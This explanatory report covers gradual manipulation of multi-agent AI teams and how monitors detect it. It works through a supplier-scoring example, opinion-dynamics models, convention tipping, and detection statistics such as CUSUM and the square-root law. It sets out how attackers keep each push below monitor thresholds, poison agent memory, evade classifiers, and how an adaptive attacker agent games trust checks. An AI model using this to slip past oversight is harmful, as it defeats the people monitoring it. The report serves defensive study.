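# Low-and-slow manipulation of AI agent teams, and the defences against it

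## What is low-and-slow manipulation of an agent team?

Low-and-slow manipulation means steering a group of AI agents through many small pushes, each too weak to set off the alarms protecting the group. A push can be a flattering sentence in a document, a slightly generous estimate in a message, or a note that an agent saves and rereads a week later. If the alarms check only one item at a time, an attacker who keeps each item unremarkable may get all of them through, and their effects add up.

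### The team and its messages

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study written for the Australian government, defines an agent by the loop it runs. A large language model plans a step, acts through tools such as a browser or a database, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions and returns the results to it.

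An agent team is several AI agents that exchange messages and make a joint decision or product. Several agents form a system once one of them can affect what another does or knows, whether through a plain-language message, a structured call from one program to another, or a file that both read and write. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by whether agents interact, regardless of how many models they run on. Ten agents that run on the same language model still count as ten if each has its own address and its output can reach the others.

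A message affects its recipient when it arrives, but shared state, such as a common file, a summary or a saved memory, lasts longer. Yang and colleagues treat shared state separately because it can reintroduce an influence after the original exchange has ended. The team must also eventually turn many opinions into one result, by a vote, an average or a lead agent's decision.

Teams like this are still uncommon outside software work. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions. The main exception was coding, where a lead agent handed parts of a job to worker agents. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code goes further, offering agent teams whose members share a task list, claim work from it and write to one another directly.

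The rest of this report uses a made-up example in which a company asks ten agents to score its suppliers. Every week the agents read the suppliers' documents, the delivery records and one another's notes, and each agent gives every supplier a score from 0 to 100. The company averages the ten scores for each supplier and buys from the one with the highest average. One supplier averages 70 and its strongest rival 74. To draw level, the supplier needs 40 more points across the ten agents. One agent could raise its score by 40, which anyone reading the scores would notice. All ten could instead raise their scores by 4, either at once or by 0.4 a week for ten weeks. A change of 0.4 may well be smaller than the difference between the scores an agent gives when it reads the same file twice.

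### The monitor and its threshold

A monitor is a system that reads messages or actions and scores how suspicious they are. The threshold is the score at which it raises an alarm. Suppose the ten agents exchange 1,000 harmless messages and 20 that carry a push. With its threshold at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor flags 10 of the harmless messages and 12 of those that carry a push.

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags: 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
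- Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags: 12 in 20, or 60%.

Someone now has to investigate 22 alarms, 10 of which are false. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms but let more pushes through. Recall and the number of false alarms each mean little without the other, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall.

Researchers therefore often report a third number, the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that the monitor scores a random attack above a random harmless item. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless messages score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an attack and a harmless message, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. A monitor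 with a fairly high AUC can still give poor protection. If a company tolerates no false alarms in this example, the threshold must be above 0.7, and the monitor catches only one of the two attacks.

A monitor's use in practice depends heavily on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a monitor that guards the company's Claude models against requests for help with dangerous weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper behind the newer version, the earlier one raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, which limited its use, as did the extra computation it required. In the new system, a probe that needs little computation reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes anything doubtful to a stronger classifier. *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, an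 explainer from the United Nations University, says the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The probe can use such a low threshold because a flag only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. After both stages, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real traffic.

A team that exchanges 2,000 harmless messages a day would get one false alarm daily at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and about 110 at 5.5%. At the same false-positive rate, a supplier's gentle exaggeration to the scoring team would be much harder to detect than a request for weapons instructions, because it hardly differs from ordinary sales copy, while the request differs sharply from ordinary conversation. As the manipulation gets weaker, its scores move closer to those of harmless messages and the AUC falls towards 0.5.

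A monitor is also limited by how much of the system it can observe. Yang and colleagues point out that a monitor placed at one spot may miss behaviour that spans several agents, a shared memory or a long run. A monitor that scores each message and then discards it cannot detect that this week's score of 0.4 follows nine others like it. A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages or sessions, so it at least has the data to add those scores up.

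### Three ways to spread an attack

The attacker can spread the pushes over time, as in the supplier case, with ten weeks of small rises instead of one large one. This works well on agents with memory, because a saved note keeps influencing them with no further effort from the attacker. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that catalogues software risks, lists cases in which poisoned memory changed an agent's behaviour long after the first contact. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on single agents, the success rate climbed steadily as the attacker got more turns, on both models tested for this effect. The number of turns also mattered more than the effort spent polishing each attempt.

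An attacker can spread manipulation over several identities, so that the same praise comes from sources that appear unconnected, such as a reviewer, a former client and a trade association. False identities controlled by one party are called sybils. Each says little, but their agreement looks like independent evidence.

The last option is to divide the content itself so that no single piece carries the harmful meaning. A decomposition attack splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic found that its earlier classifiers were vulnerable to a similar attack, in which the attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden query through computer code and has the model reassemble them. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on agent teams that tested fragments separately and together to check that the combination caused the harm. They also cite work in which a group received only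 true reports and still arrived at a false belief. A supplier could do something similar by mentioning only its early deliveries, week after week, and each report would pass a fact-check.

An attacker can use all of these at once, and banks have dealt with the combination for decades. US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains the rule and warns that breaking a sum into smaller amounts to avoid the report is itself a crime, known as structuring. The legal definition covers deposits made on several days, at several banks and through several people. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance for US bank examiners, cautions that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong, so the bank has to look at the account's history before it decides.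 Lowering the limit is not a simple fix, because it would produce more reports and law enforcement uses few of the existing ones. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from US lawmakers summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), and the letter cites a 2024 government audit which found that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The Treasury is considering higher limits, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), which would reduce banks' paperwork but also allow larger transactions to go unreported.

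### Who the attacker is, and what limits them

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by where they start: outside the system with control over something it reads, as an authorised user, inside as a member, or in shared machinery such as the coordinator or the memory store. An attacker who controls the coordinator can rewrite the average directly and has little need to work slowly. Each of the other positions allows a version of the supplier case.

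An outside user has a legitimate way to talk to the team. For example, the supplier's sales representative may answer the agents' questions and file corrections through a portal. An attacker in this position sees the agents' replies and can adjust the next message in response.

An attacker who can only supply documents is more limited. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a strict version of this case, in which a third party plants content in web pages, emails, documents or tool output and then withdraws entirely. This attacker cannot change the agent's software, write directly to its memory files or bypass the operating system's access controls. Any later harm depends on what the agent chooses to store and act on.

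The manipulator can be one of the ten agents, perhaps rented from a vendor with a stake in the outcome. It submits its own score and writes to the other nine agents, so it can shift the average both directly and by influencing their scores. This is one of the positions researchers have studied most. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations, and 42 of them kept the team's membership fixed throughout. The published evidence therefore covers a known number of bad insiders much better than newcomers who join over months.

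All of them want to influence the team's decision, so misleading a single agent is useful only to the extent that it moves the other nine or the average. The motive can be commercial. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant lasting recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Most hid an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source behind a button that offered a summary. All 31 were real businesses, not criminal hackers. These figures count attempts, and how often they worked varied by assistant and over time.

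Sellers may be able to sway AI agents with ordinary sales copy, without hiding anything. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed AI shoppers two matched products, added one sentence of sales copy to one of them, and then raised that product's price until the shopper chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of cue in that sentence, shoppers chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices. The price increase that offset the cue ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The sentences were common sales claims, such as that experts recommend the product, so a monitor that flagged them would flag most advertising. The shoppers were single agents choosing between near-identical goods, where a small nudge is most likely to change the choice, and the researchers tested the full set of cues only on GPT-4o, now an old model. Ten agents comparing suppliers that really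 differ could be much harder to sway.

The attacker also works under constraints. Every push has to stay below the threshold, and the attacker usually doesn't know where the threshold is. The attacker has only until the company signs a contract, which limits the number of rounds. Creating believable identities takes money or time. Disguise can also spoil the result. Anthropic reports that some methods of evading its classifiers cut the model's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, avoids some of these problems, mainly having to guess the threshold.

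### Injection, drift and honest error

In prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, someone plants text in material that a model reads, and the model takes it for an instruction. The whole attack is usually in one passage, which gives a monitor one conspicuous thing to find. Models have become better at resisting the bluntest kind. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for injections typed straight into the chat and higher ones for those that arrive through tools and outside content. Low-and-slow manipulation can use injections as its pushes, but it doesn't need them, since a biased fact or a generous estimate contains no instruction. The attempts by the companies that Microsoft caught fall somewhere in between. They were meant to have a lasting effect, but each was a single act that a keyword search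 could find because it contained the word "remember".

Drift is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Agents that work together for weeks change their habits, and a team may come to give punctuality more weight even if no one has manipulated it. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only when it violates a stated property or boundary. For the scoring team, the company would have to write down in advance which factors may change a score, such as price, defects and delivery times. If a score then rose with no change in any of these, that would be a violation, though not proof of an attack.

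The team's own mistakes make manipulation even harder to recognise. Reid and colleagues note that language models invent answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their confidence and respond to small changes in wording. Such errors often won't cancel out over ten agents, because agents built from the same specification share the same flaws and can all err in the same direction, which may happen to favour the supplier.

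A log of who said what to whom cannot show why the supplier's score rose, because it records the order of events but not their causes. Yang and colleagues recommend controlled replay, which here would mean running the scoring again without the supplier's contributions, or with neutral text in their place. If the score stays at its raised level, the rise came from drift or error. If it falls back towards 70, the contributions caused the rise, and the company still has to judge whether they were manipulation or fair argument.

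## How far can a small, steady push move a team?

How far one agent can move a team depends on how much weight the others give their colleagues' views, and on whether anything pulls them back to their own. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, published in 1990 to describe how people influence one another, combines both factors in one equation. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applied it to teams of language-model agents. The model suits teams that blend many opinions into one, like the ten agents that score suppliers. But when agents must all settle on the same convention, a small group may have very little effect until it reaches a certain size, and then change the convention for the whole team.

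### How an agent revises its opinion

Each agent in the model starts with an opinion, hears the others' opinions and revises its own, round after round. In the supplier case the opinion is a score. Each new score is a mix of earlier ones:

*new opinion = γ × starting opinion + (1 − γ) × α × current opinion + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × weighted average of the others' opinions*

Both γ (gamma) and α (alpha) lie between 0 and 1. Abedini and colleagues call γ stubbornness, which sets how strongly an agent's starting opinion pulls on it in every round. Resistance to peers, α, only slows changes in the agent's opinion. An agent with a high α and no stubbornness can still end up with any opinion, given enough rounds.

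If γ is 1/9 and α is 1/2, each new score takes one-ninth of its weight from the agent's starting score, four-ninths from its current score and four-ninths from the other agents' scores. An agent that starts at 70 and sees only the score of another agent, which is always 75, moves to 72.2, then 73.2, then 73.6, and settles at 74, where the pull back towards 70 balances the pull towards 75. It has moved four-fifths of the way to the other agent's score, and this fraction, 0.8, is its susceptibility, ψ (psi). In general, ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα), so raising either γ or α makes an agent less susceptible.

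### Why one unyielding agent can capture the others

Without stubbornness, γ is 0 for the nine honest agents. All ten agents exchange scores, and each honest agent gives its colleagues equal weight. The tenth agent, the attacker, answers 74 in every round. With α at 1/2, the honest agents close 1/18 of the remaining gap to 74 each round. Starting from 70, they move 0.22 points in the first round and less in each later one. They are about halfway after 12 rounds and eventually converge on 74.

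This happens because the attacker's score enters every average and the attacker is the only agent that never changes its score. Nothing pulls the honest agents back to their starting scores. Abedini and colleagues prove that a single unyielding agent eventually brings all the agreeable agents connected to it to its own position, however little weight they give it. A low weight only slows the process, and the attacker needs neither skill nor a good reputation. If an honest agent also never changed its score, the others would settle somewhere between the two.

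If the honest agents are somewhat stubborn, the attacker captures only part of the outcome. The final average is then a weighted mix of everyone's starting opinions, and the attacker's share of the outcome is its weight in this mix. The share depends on the number of agents N, the honest agents' susceptibility ψ, the weight *w* they give the attacker, and the attacker's position. In a star, one central agent (the hub) exchanges messages with all the others (the leaves), which hear only from the hub. Coding teams with a lead agent and several workers have roughly this shape. In a fully connected team, every agent hears every other.

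- Attacker at the hub of a star: 1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N
- Attacker in a fully connected team: 1/N + *w*ψ(N − 1) / [N(1 − ψ(1 − *w*))]
- Attacker at a leaf: 1/N + *w*ψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / [N(1 − ψ²(1 − *w*))]

For the supplier team, N is 10, ψ is 0.8 and *w* is 1/9, since each agent weights the other nine equally. When the attacker is at a leaf, *w* is the weight the hub gives it.

| Attacker's position | Share of the outcome | Score that lifts the average from 70 to 74 | Share if ψ falls to 0.5 | Share if the team grows to 30 |
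|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 82% | 75 | 55% | 81% |
| Fully connected team | 38% | 81 | 19% | 15% |
| Leaf of a star | 25% | 86 | 14% | 9% |

The hub supplies a tenth of the average and 80% of any shift in the other nine scores, so its share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, or 82%. It can bring the supplier level with its rival by scoring it five points above the honest score. An attacker with no influence over its colleagues would have a share of 10% and would need to add 40 points to the honest score of 70, which would put it above the maximum.

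Assuming equal weights may understate the attacker's influence, because a persuasive agent can attract more than an equal share of attention. In the fully connected team of ten, the attacker controls over half the outcome once its colleagues give it more than 20% of their attention, compared with 11% under equal weights. An attacker at a leaf needs 43% of the hub's attention to have the same control. Extra agents protect the team only if they draw attention away from the attacker. In a fully connected team of 30 where everyone still gives the attacker 1/9 of their attention, it controls 33% of the outcome, more than twice the figure in the table.

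Abedini and colleagues found that discussions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so an attacker gains little by prolonging one. The attacker could gain much more if the agents saved their final scores and started from them the following week, because their anchor would move too. By the same arithmetic, honest agents in the fully connected team would close 31% of the gap to the attacker's score in the first week and almost 90% after six weeks.

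### How closely real agents follow the equation

To test the model, Abedini and colleagues ran teams of four, six and eight agents on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The teams discussed 200 multiple-choice questions for ten rounds each, half on common sense and half on choosing a software tool. In every round, each agent reported how likely it thought each answer was. One agent was instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the other agents. The agents did not use the equation themselves. The researchers fitted it to the reported opinions afterwards, and it explained 85% to 98% of their variation, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

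The attacker's position mattered about as much as expected from the formulas. The researchers counted how many honest agents went from the right answer to a wrong one on questions that the team answered correctly without an attacker. In teams of six, the average rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a fully connected team and 24% with the attacker at a leaf.

This attacker argued openly for a wrong answer in every round, so it was steady but far from subtle. In the equation, a push half as large moves the team half as far, but the experiments didn't test whether real agents respond in proportion to small differences, such as a score of 75 when the others give 70.

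The equation also fits less well when researchers score it on changes in opinion. Opinions often barely move between rounds, so a forecast of no change can look accurate. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring the equation on the changes between rounds. In 90 discussions of medical diagnoses, with three agents each and no attacker, the equation explained only 30% to 37% of the variation in these changes. On runs the researchers had held back, it explained 4% to 12%.

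Pokharel and Dantu also found that a group could become more confident in the right diagnosis than any of its members had been at the start. The Friedkin–Johnsen equation rules this out, because it keeps every opinion within the range of the starting opinions. They suggest that each agent has a hidden belief, learned in training, which continues to influence it whatever its colleagues write. Adding this belief to the equation greatly improved predictions for Llama-3.1-70B but made them worse for gpt-oss-20b. A hidden belief could protect a team on questions whose answers the agents learned in training, but those are unlikely to include the right score for a particular supplier. The ranking of positions therefore looks more reliable than exact figures such as 38%. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), a follow-up to the work of Abedini and colleagues, proposes that the shares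 may also change from one question to the next.

A constant bias can build up even without an attacker. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each distort opinions in their own way when they exchange them in words. When agents had no anchor to their starting opinion, lopsided distortions accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus. Anchored agents running on the same models absorbed most of the error.

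### When the push comes only once

Abedini's attacker repeated its claim in every round, but *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a single intervention. The researchers replaced an agent's answer with a biased one, then let the agent continue normally. Teams of five judged whether a person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital, and the planted answer depended only on the person's gender.

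On Qwen3-8B, the model that followed the bias most, planting an answer in the central agent of a star-shaped team changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own later ones. Planting it in one, two or three of the outer agents changed almost nothing. In fully connected teams, the effect stayed small until four of the five agents had given a planted answer, and it was smaller in the second round after the intervention than in the first. A team in which each agent receives messages from several others seems to recover from one bad message, but it may not recover from an agent that keeps sending them.

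Chains, where each agent hears only the one before it, were more fragile. In a chain of agents running on Gemma-4-26B, planting the answer at the first agent changed 17% of later decisions, and planting it just before the last agent changed 30%, though this model tended to move away from the bias. The planted statements were blunt stereotypes, easy for an agent to recognise, so the result may not hold for a mild exaggeration. Agents on Qwen3-8B sometimes rejected the stereotype in writing but still reversed their decision, discounting evidence about a woman's income that they had previously accepted. Their written reasons were therefore a poor guide to what had influenced them.

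False claims also spread further from well-connected agents. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) tracked made-up statements through a network of agents over five rounds. Statements from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often reached only their neighbours.

An influence can also spread without any visible argument. *Thought Virus* used subliminal prompting, in which text with no apparent connection to a concept makes a model favour that concept. The researchers biased one of six agents this way. The bias weakened as it passed from agent to agent, but it remained measurable throughout the network in both layouts they tried. It could also make the other agents' answers to factual questions less truthful. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied open persuasion, in which an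 agent convinces others to adopt an idea and pass it on. Agents wrote the idea into files, where it survived after their working memory had been cleared. It failed to spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas. Such a warning takes almost no effort to add, but it would be less useful against a slightly generous supplier score, which looks like ordinary work.

### Three ways to make a team harder to move

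The formulas give a defender three levers: less susceptible agents, more of them, and less weight for the attacker.

A company can make its agents less susceptible by tying them to a verified database, or by telling them to examine a colleague's claim before accepting it. In the experiments by Abedini and colleagues, agents told to be stubborn and persuasive generally resisted better, except on Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, which had trouble keeping to the role. However, stubborn agents also resist good arguments. They may never agree, and a stubborn agent that is wrong gains influence over the result.

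Growing the team from four to eight agents generally reduced the attacker's success but required more computation. It helped least when the attacker was at the hub, as the formula predicts. For the scoring team, it might be better to stop routing every message through one agent than to add more agents. A company can also combine the scores in a way that limits the effect of any minority of agents, which is called robust aggregation.

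Reducing the attacker's weight avoids both drawbacks, but the team first has to find out which agents to trust less. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner test the agents on questions with known answers. The owner attached a trust score to each agent's messages and told the recipients to rely on it more than on a simple majority. One version set the scores with ten warm-up questions and then froze them. A second started all agents at the same score and updated the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. A third combined the two methods. The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker that recognised the warm-up questions and answered them correctly.

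| Model | No defence | Random updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Both methods, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The figures are the attacker's success rates. Against an ordinary attacker, which gave wrong answers from the start, the warm-up worked on all five models and random updates worked on four. The adaptive attacker exploited the frozen trust scores, because the honest agents were told to follow whoever had earned the most trust. Adding random updates reversed much of the damage, but on three of the five models the adaptive attacker still succeeded more often against the combined defence than the ordinary attacker did against no defence.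 The test was deliberately harsh because the adaptive attacker knew which questions counted, and a real attacker might not.

The supplier team also has few questions with known answers, and an attacker that scored every supplier honestly except one would pass nearly all of them. Abedini and colleagues leave such selective attackers for future work.

### When a minority can overturn a convention

A score can move by a fraction of a point, but some agreements are all or nothing. The ten agents may need a convention, a shared rule for what counts as a late delivery, to make their notes easier to compare. The limit could be one day after the promised date or one week, as long as everyone uses the same one. The critical mass is the smallest share of unyielding agents that makes a whole population change its convention.

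*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game to measure how far a small, steady push can move a team. Two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last few games, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a larger population. Although nothing rewards agreement across the whole group, groups of 24 agents settled on a single name, within about 15 rounds on three of the four models tested.

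The researchers then added committed agents, which always gave a rival name. The critical mass, meaning the share of committed agents needed to make the group switch, ranged from 2% on Llama-3-70B (one agent in 48) to 67% on Llama-2-70b (16 in 24). In similar experiments with people, it was 25%. Much of the variation came from the names, because groups developed a preference for some names even when individual agents had none, and a favoured name was harder to displace. On Llama-3.1-70B, the population dropped the weaker name without any committed agents.

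If an attacker controls half the critical mass, most of the population keeps its old convention. Once the attacker passes the critical mass, everyone switches. The effect isn't proportional to the number of agents the attacker controls, as it is when scores are averaged. The critical mass for one model is also a poor guide to the critical mass for another, so a company that changes the model behind its agents may change the critical mass without knowing it.

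In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that the positions of committed agents also affected the critical mass in simulated networks of 10,000 agents. In a network where a few agents had far more connections than the rest, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least connected ones. The averages were higher, at 9%, 21% and 37%, because some conventions were very hard to displace. In a network with more even connections, the medians were closer together, at 6%, 13% and 15%.

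When committed agents were placed at random, most models were easier to tip in a sparse network than in a population where everyone could meet everyone. On Phi-4, for example, the median critical mass for displacing a favoured convention fell from 29% in the fully connected population to 13% in the sparsest network. But on Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 24% to 31%.

Passaro and colleagues used policies extracted from four models instead of running the models live. Each policy is a table that gives the probability of each choice for every possible memory of the last five games. Earlier work had found that these tables closely reproduce the behaviour of the live models in this game. But an agent that is only a table can't become suspicious of a neighbour that insists on a name, or ask it why. The four models, which include GPT-4o, are also old by now.

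A population that resists a direct change to an attacker's preferred convention might still adopt it after first accepting an intermediate one. Measuring only how large a committed group the direct change needs can miss an easier route like this. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured that threshold for every pair within sets of conventions, such as eight words for emotions. The thresholds could differ greatly by direction. In one population, a committed group of 3% was enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63%.

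Such shortcuts were rare. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention required fewer committed agents in total than the direct change, and longer routes helped even less often. The shortcuts also tended to pass through the same few conventions, which a defender could watch more closely. Reductions in the number of committed agents were more common when a third convention was merely available, without anyone promoting it. With three conventions available, the committed agents could often stop before the change was complete and still succeed, but in 3% to 13% of cases stopping early let an unintended convention take over.

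Flint and colleagues used small open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and obtained most of their results from equations for very large populations in which any two agents can meet. They found that the critical mass can vary substantially between runs in small groups. A team of ten is small, and one agent is already 10% of it. The agents in the naming game also had no reason to prefer one name over another, whereas a scoring team could have good reasons to prefer one definition of a late delivery and to ask why a colleague wants to change it.

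## How weak a push can a detector see?

Ordinary variation can hide a gentle push in any single message. Over many messages, chance variation largely cancels out while a push of constant strength adds up, so a monitor that accumulates evidence will eventually detect it. Statisticians and engineers have worked out how long detection takes and how an attacker can avoid it. Their results assume data that behave like radio noise or sensor readings, and messages between AI agents only partly fit that assumption.

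### Why thresholds are high

Most monitors have high thresholds because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a marketplace's million accounts are hostile, and its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor flags 90 hostile accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so staff investigate about 111 harmless accounts for every hostile one they find.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless account in 11,000. If the alarm threshold were raised enough to reach that rate, the detector would miss the weakest attacks first.

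### What many messages reveal

The supplier pushes each of ten agents by 0.4 points a week, which over ten weeks adds up to the 40 points it needs. Suppose each agent reports every week how much it has changed the supplier's score. Suppose also that, without manipulation, these changes are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them lie within 2 points of zero. Each push is then 0.2 standard deviations.

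A monitor that checks reports one at a time, with a 1% false-positive rate, must set its threshold at 4.7 points. It then flags 1.7% of the reports that carry a push, hardly more than the 1% of harmless reports it flags. If it adds up 100 reports, the pushes total 40 points, while the standard deviation of the sum is only 20 points because random variations partly cancel. In general, the total push grows in proportion to the number of reports, and the chance variation grows with the square root of that number.

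| Reports added up | Total push | Standard deviation of the sum | Recall at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | 2 points | 1.7% | 0.56 |
| 25 | 10 points | 10 points | 9% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 40 points | 20 points | 37% | 0.92 |
| 400 | 160 points | 40 points | 95% | 0.998 |

The supplier reaches its goal after 100 reports, and by then even a monitor that has added up all 100 misses the manipulation 63% of the time.

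### Measuring the evidence in a message

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence a monitor gains per report, on average, when an attack is under way. The calculation starts with the ratio of a report's probability under the attack to its probability in normal traffic. For example, a report of a 2-point rise is 1.2 times as likely under the attack, and a report of no change is 0.98 times as likely. These ratios multiply across independent reports, so their natural logarithms, here 0.18 and −0.02, add up. The KL divergence is the average of such logarithms over reports made under the attack.

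When an attack only shifts the average of a normal distribution, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Dong and Teixeira, 2026) uses the general form of this formula for constant sensor biases. For the supplier's shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the divergence is 0.2²/2, or 0.02 per report. Because the shift is squared, halving it cuts the evidence per report to a quarter.

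If one account in 10,000 is hostile, a monitor needs evidence totalling about 9.2 on the same scale (the natural logarithm of 10,000) before an account is as likely to be hostile as harmless. At 0.02 per report, that takes about 460 reports.

KL divergence also limits how well any possible monitor can detect an attack. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2022) uses a bound which implies that a monitor's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(1 − e^−K), where K is the total KL divergence of everything the monitor has observed. If K is 0.01, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can have a recall of at most 11%.

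### The square-root law

An attacker who wants to stay hidden for n messages has to keep the total evidence below some limit, C. With a push of δ standard deviations per message, the total is nδ²/2. The push can therefore be at most δ = √(2C/n), which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Together, the pushes add up to at most nδ = √(2Cn), which grows only with the square root of n.

For the supplier, 100 pushes of 0.4 points, or 40 points in total, gave a 37% chance of detection. To keep that chance the same over 400 messages, it must halve each push to 0.2 points, for a total of 80. Over 10,000 messages, it can add only 0.04 points at a time, for a total of 400. Sending four times as many messages therefore doubles the influence it can hide. A monitor that adds up evidence makes the attacker far less efficient, but without a deadline the total has no limit.

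The law comes from research on hidden radio messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved that a sender whose signal is masked by normally distributed noise can hide a number of bits proportional to √n in n uses of the channel. A sender who tries to hide more is either certain to be caught in the long run or unable to get the message through without errors.

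The same scaling appears in quite different systems. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) considers someone who slips extra jobs into a queue that serves another person's work. The number of jobs that can go unnoticed grows with √n, whether the observer counts the jobs served in each busy period or times the period. Counting is at least as informative as timing, so a better choice of measurement can reduce the number of hidden jobs, but that number still grows with √n. The law doesn't require normally distributed noise either. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) derives an upper limit on the multiplier of √n for a broad class of noise distributions.

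The law has exceptions. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proved it for channels with a finite set of symbols, provided that no mixture of the non-silent symbols looks like silence to the observer. If some mixture does, a sender can imitate silence while transmitting. The survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes another exception, in which the sender hides information in the timing of jobs in a queue. The hidden information can then grow in proportion to n if the sender and receiver share a long enough secret key in advance.

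### Keeping a running total

Adding up all messages from the beginning works poorly when an attack starts late. If 1,000 harmless reports precede the supplier's 100 pushes, the random variation in those reports hides the pushes, and recall falls from 37% to 4%. The monitor needs a way to discard old traffic without knowing when the attack began.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, does this with one running total:

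1. The total starts at zero.
2. Each new message adds its evidence, the logarithm described above. For a push of 0.2 standard deviations, this is 0.2 times the reported change, in standard deviations, minus 0.02.
3. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero.
4. If the total reaches a chosen limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the agents report changes of +2, −1, +3 and −4 points. These add 0.18, −0.12, 0.28 and −0.42, so the total goes to 0.18, 0.06 and 0.34, then resets to zero because it would otherwise be negative. Harmless reports lower the total by 0.02 on average, so it keeps returning to zero, whereas attacked reports raise it by 0.02 on average. Because of the resets, an attacker can't use a year of good behaviour to offset later attacked reports.

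Among all rules with at least a given average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest average detection delay when the attack starts at the worst moment for the detector. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) summarises the classic proof, which requires independent messages and exact knowledge of their distribution before and after the change.

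The usual estimate of the delay is the logarithm of the time between false alarms divided by the KL divergence. With one false alarm per 10,000 messages, this gives 9.2/0.02, or about 460 messages. This estimate is crude for weak pushes, and more exact formulas by Ramtin and colleagues give an alarm limit of 5.3 and an average delay of about 217 messages. A monitor that judges each message separately would need about 4,600 messages at the same rate of false alarms. Testing separate blocks of 100 messages would take about 270 messages if the attack started at the beginning of a block.

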